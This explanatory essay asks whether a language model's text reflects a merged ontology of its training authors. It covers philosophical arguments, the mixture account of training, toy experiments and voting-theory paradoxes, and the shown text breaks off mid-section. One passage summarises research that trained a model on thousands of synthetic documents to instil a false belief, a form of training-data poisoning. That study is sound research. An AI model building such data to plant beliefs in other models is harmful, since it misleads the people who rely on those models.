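# Whether a language model's text reflects the combined ontological views of the authors it was trained on

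## The claim and the argument behind it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text after training on an enormous body of text written by people. Those people, the training authors, hold views about what kinds of things exist and how those kinds relate. For example, they believe that whales are animals, that a debt has no weight, and that a party is an event while a cake is an object. People rarely write such views down because they rarely need to. Philosophers call an account of this sort an ontology, and computer scientists use the same word for formal versions that help databases share information. Both groups have reason to ask whether a model's text reflects a combination of its training authors' ontologies. The question is practical for computer scientists because people who build formal ontologies already use language models to help them.

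Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for the difference between a monkey and a hammer. ChatGPT described the monkey as a primate known for its intelligence and social behaviour, and the hammer as a tool for driving nails. It said the main difference is that one is a living organism and the other an inanimate object. The question mentioned neither of these ontological categories. The phrasing of the answer also suggests that nothing could belong to both, and it links a kind of object to what people use it for.

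### How a model produces text

A language model is a function that takes the text so far, called the context, and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) gives the example of a page that ends mid-sentence, with Harry Potter "at a loss to know how to". The next word could easily be "destroy" or "find", but is unlikely to be "sandwich". The program running the model picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the function again. The context includes the user's prompt from the start, so every later token depends on it.

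A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. The program usually raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose "destroy" has probability 0.6, "find" 0.3 and "reach" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking "destroy" approaches one. ChatGPT runs above zero, so the same question can get different answers. Earlier turns in a conversation can also change an answer, because they are part of the context.

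This loop doesn't require a list of categories. The answer included "living organism" because training had made those tokens probable after a question about a monkey and a hammer. But the loop doesn't explain what happens inside the function, where billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, turn a context into probabilities.

### Three things called an ontology

Asking whether a model "has an ontology" can be confusing because the word has three established meanings, which Köhler and Neuhaus distinguish. An ontology can be a document, such as a release of ChEBI, a downloadable formal catalogue of chemical kinds. It can be a conceptualisation, which is the way a person or group divides up a subject, written down or not. It can also be the categories of reality itself, regardless of what anyone thinks about them.

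Their example of the second meaning, a conceptualisation, is the anatomy of Galen, a second-century physician. Galen divided the body into parts and assigned them functions. He held, for instance, that the liver makes the blood. If a computer scientist typed Galen's organs and their relations into a file today, the file would be an ontology in the first sense. It might represent Galen's views perfectly, but it would be a poor guide to the third meaning, the actual make-up of human bodies. People who write such files usually want all three to match. Galen's conceptualisation is far from reality, though with luck science narrows such gaps.

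Köhler and Neuhaus hold that a language model does not use an ontology in any of these senses. It has access to reality only through documents. Some of those documents may be formal ontologies, but training treats them like any other text, such as Magna Carta, and the finished model contains no copy of either. Köhler and Neuhaus also think it is a category mistake to attribute a conceptualisation to a system that understands nothing.

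### The parrot and its trainer

They then raise an argument against their own view, starting with a parrot trained to say "There are possible worlds!" Nobody would take the parrot for a modal realist, a philosopher who holds that other possible worlds exist just as ours does, because it has no message to convey and doesn't understand the concepts. Still, the sentence came from somewhere, and the obvious source is the trainer.

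1. A parrot understands nothing of what it says, yet its words reflect the conceptualisation of its trainer.
2. A language model stands to its training authors as the parrot stands to its trainer, because training runs through millions of their documents.
3. So the model's words reflect the conceptualisations of those millions of authors.
4. So the model has learned a conceptualisation in which theirs have run together into one.

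Köhler and Neuhaus reject the conclusion in a few sentences. A model generates text one token at a time from a function that maps contexts to probabilities. Its sentences therefore depend on the prompt, and even a minor change to the prompt may produce sentences that contradict the earlier ones. Because the statements in such texts often cannot all be true together, the texts can hardly express a coherent view of what exists. They conclude that the parameters contain no implicit conceptualisation that the right prompt could bring out.

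This reply disputes the fourth step and leaves the first three largely unchallenged. The point about tokens gives it less support than it seems to, because a program that looked up every word in ChEBI before printing it would also be a function from contexts to probabilities, and it would have a definite ontology behind it. The reply therefore depends mainly on the model's contradictions. If the model had learned one combined view, its answers would agree, and they often don't. How much follows from that depends on how often the answers conflict and what else could explain the conflict. People also contradict themselves, especially about things they rarely think about, such as shadows and holes, and nobody concludes that they have no conceptualisation at all.

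Every later step in the argument relies on the word "reflect" in the first step. A trainer who finds modal realism ridiculous might teach the bird that sentence as a joke. The sentence would still be about possible worlds, and they would still have to exist for it to be true. But a visitor who took it as a report of the trainer's beliefs would be wrong. The trainer surely passes a category on to the bird, but may or may not pass on the belief.

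### Whether text can carry categories without understanding

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and not by meaning. Bender and colleagues argue that people in conversation share common ground, intend to convey something and keep track of what the other person is thinking, but training data contains only the written forms that result. They conclude that a reader who finds a coherent outlook in a model's text has supplied the coherence, out of a habit of imagining an author behind any string of words.

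"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes close to claiming that a model's text carries the ontology of the people who wrote its training data. It argues that people's utterances reflect their worldviews and that a model picks up the associations in them. Several of its examples involve classification. Writing "woman doctor" treats "doctor" alone as meaning a man. "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal immigrants" put the same people into different categories. Calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" classes it as childish behaviour. A system that has learned only which words occur together will reproduce these classifications without any idea of what a doctor is.

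The label does not imply plain copying, either. Emily Bender returned to the metaphor in an interview that Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) published as *Unsafe AI for Education*. Asked whether the output isn't often new, Bender answered that "stochastic" covers this: the system parrots its data back at random according to a probability distribution, and so not verbatim. Bender would also rather take the metaphor from the verb "to parrot", repeating without understanding, and leave real parrots and their inner lives out of it. (Some copying does occur. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* mentions work that extracted personal information from a model's training data, so the remark that a trained model contains no copy of Magna Carta may be too strong for a text that famous. A memorised document is still only one document among millions.)

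The parrot description goes wrong when it infers "no meaning" from "no intentions". In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the example of a photocopier. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. It still does on a photocopy of the page, even if the page fell into a broken machine that was making copies by accident. The photocopier doesn't need to understand the word for the copy to have what they call derivative meaning, which comes through a causal chain that leads back to someone who meant something by it.

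Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald work up to that case through two simpler programs. The first draws single words at random from its data. Each word is a copy and keeps its borrowed meaning, but the arrangement of the words does not come from the data. If the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole is an accident, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. The second program receives a sentence and swaps every name in it for another name from its data. It might turn the Shakespeare sentence into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That is false, and perhaps nobody had ever thought it before, but it plainly means something, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the sentence it received.

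Lederman and Mahowald propose that a modern model preserves intelligibility. Preserving grammar would not be enough for a model that writes whole pages, because a sentence such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Their rough test is whether a model trained on intelligible text would reliably write intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would write gibberish. Everyday observation confirms the first half. They call the second extremely plausible but do not test it.

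The same test could be applied to categories by training a model on text whose authors never separated living things from lifeless ones, then checking whether it still sorts the monkey from the hammer in that way. It probably would not, though neither Lederman and Mahowald nor Köhler and Neuhaus trained a model to find out. In the sentence about Obama, the ideas of a person, a birth and a year all come from the data, but the statement that joins them does not come from any author. A model can therefore use only its authors' categories and still assert something that none of them believed.

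Lederman and Mahowald raise the main objection to their own account. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and then give true facts under the new name. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably no author in the training data ever called him that, so the model cannot have borrowed the name's reference from the data. They also describe, but do not test, a harder variant in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist before either.

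They look for a human whose intentions could give the new name its meaning, and consider the people who rate a model's answers during training, the builders, the user and the reader. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but each runs into difficulties. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should count novel reference as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions of some limited sort.

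This objection matters less for categories than for names. Marion Starlight is a person who wrote a pamphlet, sat on a committee and was executed, and all of those kinds are old. The example shows a model attaching a new word to a thing without an author's help, but it doesn't show a model coming up with a kind of thing that no author had thought of. The objection is still a problem for Köhler and Neuhaus in another way, because if Lederman and Mahowald are right, crediting a model with a conceptualisation is no longer an obvious category mistake. Someone who wants to deny that a model has one would have to look at how it behaves.

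A third group compares models with institutions. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, place them in a line with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, and an election result summarizes what voters want. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy, meaning that they are incomplete and selective and that the original details cannot be recovered from them. In their account, a language model is a lossy summary of a vast body of human text, and people can also use it to rework that text in new ways. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, adds a point that bears on the parrot comparison. Culture always passes between minds through something outside them, such as spoken words, a diagram or a demonstration. People learn categories from books, so a carrier does not need a mind to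 convey categories.

On this view, the connection between authors and output is literal. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, which develops the same position, a person with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to individual sources and the people who wrote them. According to the same essay, however, some of the abstractions inside a model may correspond to no human concept. Those would be an exception to the model's borrowing from authors, at least if they appeared in the model's text.

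Critics of the cultural view mostly object to calling language models a "technology". *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes the models as products of cultural evolution and also as new agents within it, which filter, recombine and increasingly create what people read. A library does none of these things without people. Farrell, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, admits that the label is too broad as it stands and divides it into four perspectives. Yet being an agent would not make a model independent of its sources, since people are agents too and inherit nearly all of their categories from other people.

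The first step of the parrot argument therefore holds in a weaker form. A language model can reproduce the categories in its authors' text equally well whether it understands nothing or a little. Whether its output also reflects the authors' beliefs is a separate question, as is whether it combines the beliefs of millions of people into a single view.

### Origin, matching and coherence

The numbered argument fails to distinguish between claims that need different evidence. Glaciers illustrate the differences. In separate sessions, ChatGPT gave Köhler and Neuhaus conflicting answers on whether a glacier is an object, like a stone, or an occurrence, like the flight of a bird, but its answer stayed the same within each session. As an invented example, seven in ten training authors might treat glaciers as objects and three in ten might treat them as occurrences.

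The origin claim is that the categories in a model's text come from its training authors. The case for it is good, and it holds for glaciers if the training text already contained both ways of classifying them. The training authors are the main source of the categories, but not the only influence on which ones appear. Farrell and colleagues point out that recent models also depend on tens of thousands of people who rate outputs during later training, and on the users who write the prompts. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) attributes the cultural patterns in model output to the scale of the data, the architecture and the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour.

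The matching claim is that the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of its training authors' views. For glaciers, the model would answer "object" about seven times out of ten. Nothing in the parrot argument supports this. A model could learn both classifications from its training authors and still answer "object" every time. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about what is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare, which suggests that models would represent minority views less accurately. Even a perfect match would reflect only the training authors, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* stresses that people in privileged positions are overrepresented among them.

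Step 4 of the argument is a different claim, the coherence claim, that the model holds one consistent view combined from those of its training authors. A seven-to-three split in its answers across sessions would support the matching claim but be a problem for the coherence claim. A model that always answered "object" would be consistent about glaciers but would misrepresent three in ten authors.

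Specialists who build ontologies tend to doubt the coherence claim. Neuhaus gave a talk on it in March 2024, and the Ontolog Forum's *LLMs, Ontologies and KGs* (2024) records the written discussion. Michael Gruninger agreed that models contain no ontology. Dan Brickley wrote that they have no single unified view, that "they contain multitudes", and that this is their great strength. Alexandru Todor thought coherence depended on the training data. He argued that a model trained on scientific papers would have difficulty producing a consensus because the papers contradict each other, but that one trained on standards documents might do better because they record agreements already negotiated. Gary Berg-Cross replied that using an existing consensus is different from building one by reasoning.

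In *The illusory goal of automating ontology development*, Neuhaus and Hastings repeat a related point from their earlier work, that developing an ontology creates a consensus and does not merely represent one. Experts who write an ontology together commonly find that they have meant different things by the same word, and they have to settle the difference. The training authors never had that discussion. If Neuhaus and Hastings are right, the documents did not already contain a combined view, and training would have had to construct one. That could have happened, but the parrot comparison gives no reason to expect it, since a parrot with one trainer has no differing views to reconcile.

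Separating the claims resolves an apparent contradiction in Köhler and Neuhaus. In their introduction, they call the ontological distinctions that models make "a distillation" of those made by the people who wrote millions of texts, but they later deny that a model contains an implicit conceptualisation. The first statement is about where the distinctions in the text come from, and the second is about whether the model holds one coherent view. Similarly, a drawer has no view about loans, even if it holds letters in which a hundred people draw many distinctions between loans and gifts.

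Under their working definition, a text has an ontological commitment to a kind of thing if and only if it logically entails that such things exist. For example, "A hammer is an inanimate object", said of a hammer on the table, entails that at least one inanimate object exists, no matter who or what produced the sentence. They then use "ontology" in a fourth sense, for a set of sentences that describes how the kinds in a text relate and agrees with the text as far as possible. They can therefore describe a "stable core" of commitments across many conversations with ChatGPT, and publish it as a hierarchy of categories, without attributing any concepts to the program.

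"Distillation" is still a stronger word than their evidence allows, because they questioned a chatbot and did not examine what its training authors had written. They add that the result may approximate the common-sense ontology behind everyday talk, which moves from the origin claim towards the matching claim, and they did not test the matching claim. The core may be stable only because nearly all training authors agree that monkeys are alive and hammers are not, in which case training had no differing views to combine. Cases like glaciers are harder because the training authors disagree about them.

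## What next-token training does with text by authors who disagree

Suppose some training text treats glaciers as objects and some treats them as occurrences. Nobody marks which authors are right, and training doesn't settle the question. What the model learns from the disagreement depends on the quantity that training minimises.

### The training objective

In the first stage of training, which produces a base model, a program takes real text and checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then adjusts the parameters to raise those probabilities a little. The penalty for setting them too low is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write in essentially this form:

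L(q) = E[−log q(x)], for x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of the training text, x is a document, q(x) is the probability the model assigns to x, and E takes the average. A document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the penalty into a sum with one term per token.

Suppose that seven of every ten training sentences that begin "A glacier is an" continue with "object" and three with "occurrence". If the model gives "object" a probability of q and "occurrence" 1 − q, its average loss at that point is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.61 when q is 0.7 and 1.39 when q is 0.99. The last loss is the highest of the three because "occurrence" has a probability of only 0.01 but appears in three sentences of every ten. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at exactly 0.7. The same reasoning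 holds for every context, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the training text.

When many authors wrote the text, that distribution is a mixture. Drawing from it amounts to picking a source at random and then drawing a document from that source:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₖpₖ(x)

The weights w add up to one. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the sources have equal weights, the function that minimises the loss is the mean of their distributions. Averaging distributions is very different from averaging opinions. If half the authors say a river is 300 kilometres long and half say 500, the ideal model writes "300" half the time and "500" half the time, and never "400". It doesn't call a glacier partly an object and partly an occurrence unless some author did. The objective therefore favours something like the matching claim,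 but with shares of text instead of shares of people, and gives no direct support to the coherence claim.

No real model reaches the ideal, which according to Kalai and colleagues would take a prohibitive amount of data. Base models do come close in one respect, which is that they are often well calibrated. Answers to which they give a probability of 70 per cent turn out to be right about 70 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues show that this happens because training can still improve a model if rescaling its probabilities would lower its loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are also calibrated over the meanings of whole answers, though it used only four datasets. Calibration is weak evidence for matching. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass the calibration test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* without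 having learned anything. Such tests also use questions that have right answers, and it isn't obvious that "Is a glacier an object?" has one.

A temperature near zero can also undo a match after training, because the model then says "object" every time instead of seven times in ten. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the sources, and they tested the idea on chess. They trained models on games from the website Lichess, admitting only players below a certain rating. The model that had seen ratings up to 1000 played at around 1500 when the temperature was 0.001. Players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. A model that had seen ratings up to 1500 did not surpass its players, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vote only helps when the data is diverse enough. (Votes on several linked statements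 raise a further problem, since the winning answers may not fit together.)

### What sets the weights

A group's weight is its share of the text, however many people belong to it, so people who publish nothing have no weight. If seven authors who treat glaciers as objects write one page each, and three glaciologists who treat them as occurrences write ten pages each, then 30 of the 37 pages treat glaciers as occurrences. The ideal model therefore answers "occurrence" 81 per cent of the time, even though most authors treat glaciers as objects.

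The builders of a model then change the shares. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this process in unusual detail for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the model's text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The builders started with 252.6 billion documents and removed spam, pages that were too short or too long, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Because of the language filter, the views of people who write only in Finnish have almost no weight in this model.

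The Olmo builders then chose the mix of topics. They trained many small models on different mixes, scored them on a set of tests weighted towards science, mathematics and code, and used the scores to predict which mix would do best. The chosen mix had a far larger share of text on science and software than the web does. Within each topic, a classifier rated pages for quality. In one example in *Olmo 3*, the worst 40 per cent of pages are dropped and the best 5 per cent appear seven times. The classifier was trained partly on simple explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so an author who explains things simply and patiently probably gets more weight in training than one who holds the same views but writes badly.

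The resulting mix was 76 per cent web pages and 14 per cent academic documents, with Wikipedia and Wikibooks at 0.04 per cent. A shorter second stage used another 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, including reasoning that other language models had written. Part of the training text therefore has no direct human author.

Model builders also disagree about how to handle duplicate text. The Olmo builders removed duplicates and then repeated the pages they rated highly. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, treats duplication as an indirect sign of quality. The model's builders gave a web document with two to five copies a weight of 3, and one with more than a thousand copies a weight of 10. A paragraph about glaciers copied on 2,000 websites would therefore count once under the Olmo policy (before any adjustment for quality), ten times under the K2-V2 policy,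 and 2,000 times if nobody had removed or reweighted duplicates.

Repetition has roughly the effect that the mixture account predicts. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared documents that a small model had seen between one and 32 times, and found that their measured effect on the model grew in proportion to the number of copies. But *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts over the course of training and found that models learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times. This suggests that when a fact appears in training may matter as well as how often.

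For most models, outsiders can't work out how heavily each source was weighted in training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited what developers disclosed about training data for 41 models in 17 families. Later reports in a family tended to replace the earlier breakdown by named source with broad descriptions or proportions by category. Anyone testing the matching claim on such a model can collect its answers but can't compare them with the distribution of views in its training data.

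### An encyclopedia by authors who contradict each other

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small world of simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals" and "elephants are not small", in which the authors' beliefs were known exactly. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the propositions that contradict each other. Each type writes a third of an encyclopedia, and each article states only what its single author believes.

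Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called its hidden state, which here had 512 entries. The training data had no author labels.

Andreas then had the trained network write articles. Of these, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent fitted a B-type author, and 36 per cent fitted only an O-type author. Two articles could easily contradict each other, but most were internally consistent. The articles that fitted only an O-type author do not indicate a failure of learning, because a third of the training text came from authors who accept contradictions.

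To write this way, the network has to track which type of author wrote the text it is continuing. Andreas tested this by training a linear classifier on the hidden state at the fifth token of each article. The classifier identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy on held-out articles. The hidden state also influenced what the network wrote. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for A-type articles, 89 per cent of its output was A-type and the rest was O-type.

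Andreas concludes that such a network as a whole has no belief about any given proposition. Beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context", meaning the author whose text the network is continuing. This bears on step 4 of the parrot argument, because the network learned its authors' views very well, including which beliefs go together, and still did not merge them into a single view.

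The toy world has only three types of author, while the web has millions of people who share some beliefs and not others. Its authors list facts at random, but people write for a purpose, and Andreas grants that human beliefs are too complicated to represent as lists of propositions. Real models also track the author less reliably. Andreas quotes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 contradicting itself in a way no coherent author would, writing that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them as a child.

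In an earlier experiment, which Andreas also discusses, Alec Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on real text: 82 million Amazon reviews, whose writers constantly disagree about whether products are any good. The training data did not include star ratings, yet a single number in the network's hidden state came to track whether a review was favourable. That number predicted whether film reviews were positive with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing it high or low made the network generate praise or complaints. Liking a product is a much simpler attitude than a view about what exists, but here too the network learned to distinguish opposing opinions and could produce either.

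### How a prompt changes the mixture

An ideal predictor treats the prompt as evidence about which source it comes from. By Bayes' rule, the weight of source i after a prompt c is

wᵢ(c) = wᵢpᵢ(c) / [w₁p₁(c) + … + wₖpₖ(c)]

The next token then comes from the mixture with these new weights. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) uses a related idea to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The paper treats the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks, and the examples indicate which task to perform.

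Viruses make a good test case because biologists disagree about whether they are alive. Suppose that authors who call them living wrote 60 per cent of the relevant text, and authors who call them non-living wrote 40 per cent. A certain technical word appears in 10 per cent of the first group's documents and 40 per cent of the second group's. For a prompt that contains the word, the first group's share is

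(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.22 ≈ 0.27

If each group always answers according to its view, the ideal model outputs "living" 60 per cent of the time before the word appears and about 27 per cent afterwards. A second word with the same frequencies, occurring independently of the first within each group, would lower the share to about 9 per cent. At a temperature near zero, the first word alone switches the answer from always "living" to always "non-living".

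A perfect learner would therefore produce the contradictions that Köhler and Neuhaus point to, so those contradictions don't show that training failed to absorb the authors' views. This doesn't undermine their conclusion that the model has no single coherent view, because a perfect learner wouldn't have one either.

The same calculation can explain why ChatGPT changed its mind about glaciers between sessions but not within them. Its first answer becomes part of the context. Authors who have just called a glacier an object rarely call it an occurrence two sentences later, so after the first answer nearly all the weight lies with one group. Technical vocabulary, a change of language, or a sentence stating the user's profession can all shift the weights in the same way, as long as they go with different views in the training text. (Post-training complicates this for assistants, since it favours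 a particular persona from the start.)

Irrelevant formatting would not change an ideal predictor's answer. Suppose both groups put two spaces after a full stop in 30 per cent of their documents. The factor of 0.3 then appears in every term of the formula and cancels, leaving the share at 60 per cent. A model that changes its answer because of the extra space has therefore departed from the ideal. Some formatting is relevant, since numbered references, for instance, may be more common among virologists. But to move the share from 60 to 27 per cent, a feature has to be four times as common in one group as in the other, which is hard to believe of a blank line. Prompts in a format that rarely occurs in the training text are a bigger problem, because the model has had little chance to learn what should follow them.

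### Which version wins when documents conflict

The mixture account predicts that a model will reproduce conflicting versions of a claim in proportion to how much of its training text contains each one. Several experiments have tested this by training models on documents written to contradict each other.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem. Krestnikov measured how much probability the models gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent.

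Earlier tests usually compared the correct answer with just one wrong answer, which makes models look better than they are. If an error can take ten forms, a model that copies the frequencies in its training text may give the correct answer 50 per cent of the time and each wrong one 5 per cent. It would win every comparison even though it is no more likely to be right than wrong.

On the stricter measure, the correct solution got 59 per cent against random errors in a model with 86 million parameters, but had no advantage in smaller models. It got about half against the false rule at every size. The pattern was similar in models of up to 3 billion parameters, where correct solutions got 54 to 57 per cent against random errors and 49 to 51 per cent against a consistent rule. When the false rule accounted for 60 per cent of the solutions, the false version scored higher in 72 per cent of pairs,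 and when it accounted for 80 per cent, the false version scored higher in 90 per cent of pairs. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme that turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo", and training did not filter out that falsehood either.

The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. It did slightly worse than the correct solution, which got about 56 per cent, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The main result still fits disagreements about categories rather well. Authors who call viruses living and authors who call them non-living each follow a consistent rule, so training should preserve both. Training slightly discounts errors that have no pattern. However, these were small models trained mostly on synthetic mathematics, and Krestnikov leaves open what happens when real bodies of knowledge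 compete.

Which of two conflicting claims a model favours can depend on signs of where the documents came from, as well as on how often each claim appears. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people in different styles and trained Meta's Llama 2 on equal amounts of each. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper's facts a higher probability in 64 per cent of test statements. It also favoured correctly spelt biographies over misspelt ones in about 60 per cent of cases. Writing the test statements in the style of a novel made no real difference, though on the simplest mixture account it should have favoured the novels' facts.

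Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which styles tend to agree with the rest of the text. They tested this by adding more biographies that supported either the newspapers or the novels. When both had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when the novels had nine times as much support, it reversed. The preference seems to come from training the model to predict documents, since newspaper text is a better guide to what other documents will contain.

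The effect doesn't require a familiar style. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) marked definitions with meaningless strings of letters. One string always came with definitions that agreed with the other training data, and another with definitions that conflicted with it. When the model later trained on new definitions, it made more use of those with the reliable string, a small but significant difference. In one test, though, definitions with a string the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain.

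In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that the credibility of a claim's source had almost no effect. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on synthetic documents that all asserted the same falsehood, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made no difference. The documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and agreed on the details. Instilling a false claim usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, needed more. The results may differ from those of Li and colleagues because all the new documents supported the same claim, so there was no rival set with different credentials, and the institutions named had no track record in the experiment.

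Conflicts within a prompt differ from conflicts in training data because the model processes both versions at once and its parameters don't change. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse the preference.

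None of this shows whether a model stores both versions or only a compromise between them. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, examined the internal layers of four models to find out. They gave each model further training on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer. They trained a second copy of each model with the conflicting biographies removed. In both copies of GPT-2 XL, the layers gradually narrowed down an answer. From layer 40 of 48, predictions became less certain again in the copy trained on conflicting biographies, but more certain in the second copy. The other three models showed the same pattern.

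Pham and colleagues then copied the activity of a single late layer from the conflict-free model into the conflicted one. Copying the most effective layer changed the answer to the other biography's version in 21 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing facts, which would mean that the model keeps both answers and selects one late in its computation. The evidence is weaker for conflicts about real-world facts, where the same intervention worked in only 14 to 43 per cent of cases. A model can also swap one university for another without changing much else, whereas someone who decides that a glacier is an occurrence has to reconsider rivers, clouds and flames.

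## Whether many consistent views add up to one consistent view

Views about categories come in linked sets, so a model that combined its training authors' views would have to combine whole sets. Training doesn't aim at this, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture of their views. But a combined view may be implicit in the authors' views anyway, and a good enough learner might find it. Voting theory offers a precise way to check whether such a view exists, because a committee faces the same task when it turns its members' opinions into a single position.

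### Three authors on shadows

Consider three statements, where "concrete" means existing in space and time, as a stone does and a number does not:

- p: Shadows are physical phenomena.
- q: All physical phenomena are concrete.
- r: Shadows are concrete.

Anyone who accepts p and q has to accept r. Author 1 accepts all three. Author 2 accepts only p, perhaps thinking that a shadow is a physical absence of light and that absences aren't concrete. Author 3 accepts only q, perhaps thinking that an absence is not a physical phenomenon.

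| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each author is consistent, but the majority position contradicts itself, and nobody holds it.

List and Pettit (2002) call this pattern the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure against electrocution. Each will vote yes only if they think the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote no even though a majority accepts each condition.

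Authors can disagree about many things and still have a consistent majority view. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that majority voting is guaranteed to give consistent results exactly when the logical links between statements reduce to links between two statements at a time. Examples of such links are "if it is a monkey, it is an animal" and "nothing is both an object and an occurrence". Some real ontologies contain little else. Neuhaus and Hastings (2022), in *Ontology Development is Consensus Creation, Not (Merely) Representation*, count 52 axioms in one version of Basic Formal Ontology, a widely used top-level ontology; 34 place one category inside another and 18 rule out overlap between categories. If all authors accepted those axioms and disagreed only about where shadows belong, the majority's answers would be consistent.

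The vote on shadows gives an inconsistent result because the authors also disagree about q, a general principle, so three logically connected statements are in dispute. A choice between three categories can also give an inconsistent result. If everyone agrees that a shadow must be an object, a process or a property, and a third of the authors choose each, then a majority rejects each category even though everyone agrees that one of them must be correct.

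Most people have never written about whether shadows are concrete. In *Ontology Merging as Social Choice*, Porello and Endriss apply voting theory to formal ontologies and treat a missing statement as no opinion rather than a rejection. If authors 2 and 3 each wrote down only the one statement they accept, the majority would accept p and q, and r would follow. The combined view would be consistent, though only one of the three authors expressed it. The contradiction returns if authors 2 and 3 both write that shadows are abstract and everyone agrees that nothing is both abstract and concrete.

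### The List–Pettit theorem

A cleverer rule than majority voting might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit proved that no rule works if it has to meet some modest conditions. They consider two or more people who judge at least two independent statements, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts every statement or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed, which means that the person also accepts whatever follows from them. The rule has to satisfy three conditions:

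- Universal domain: it accepts any combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: the result for a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

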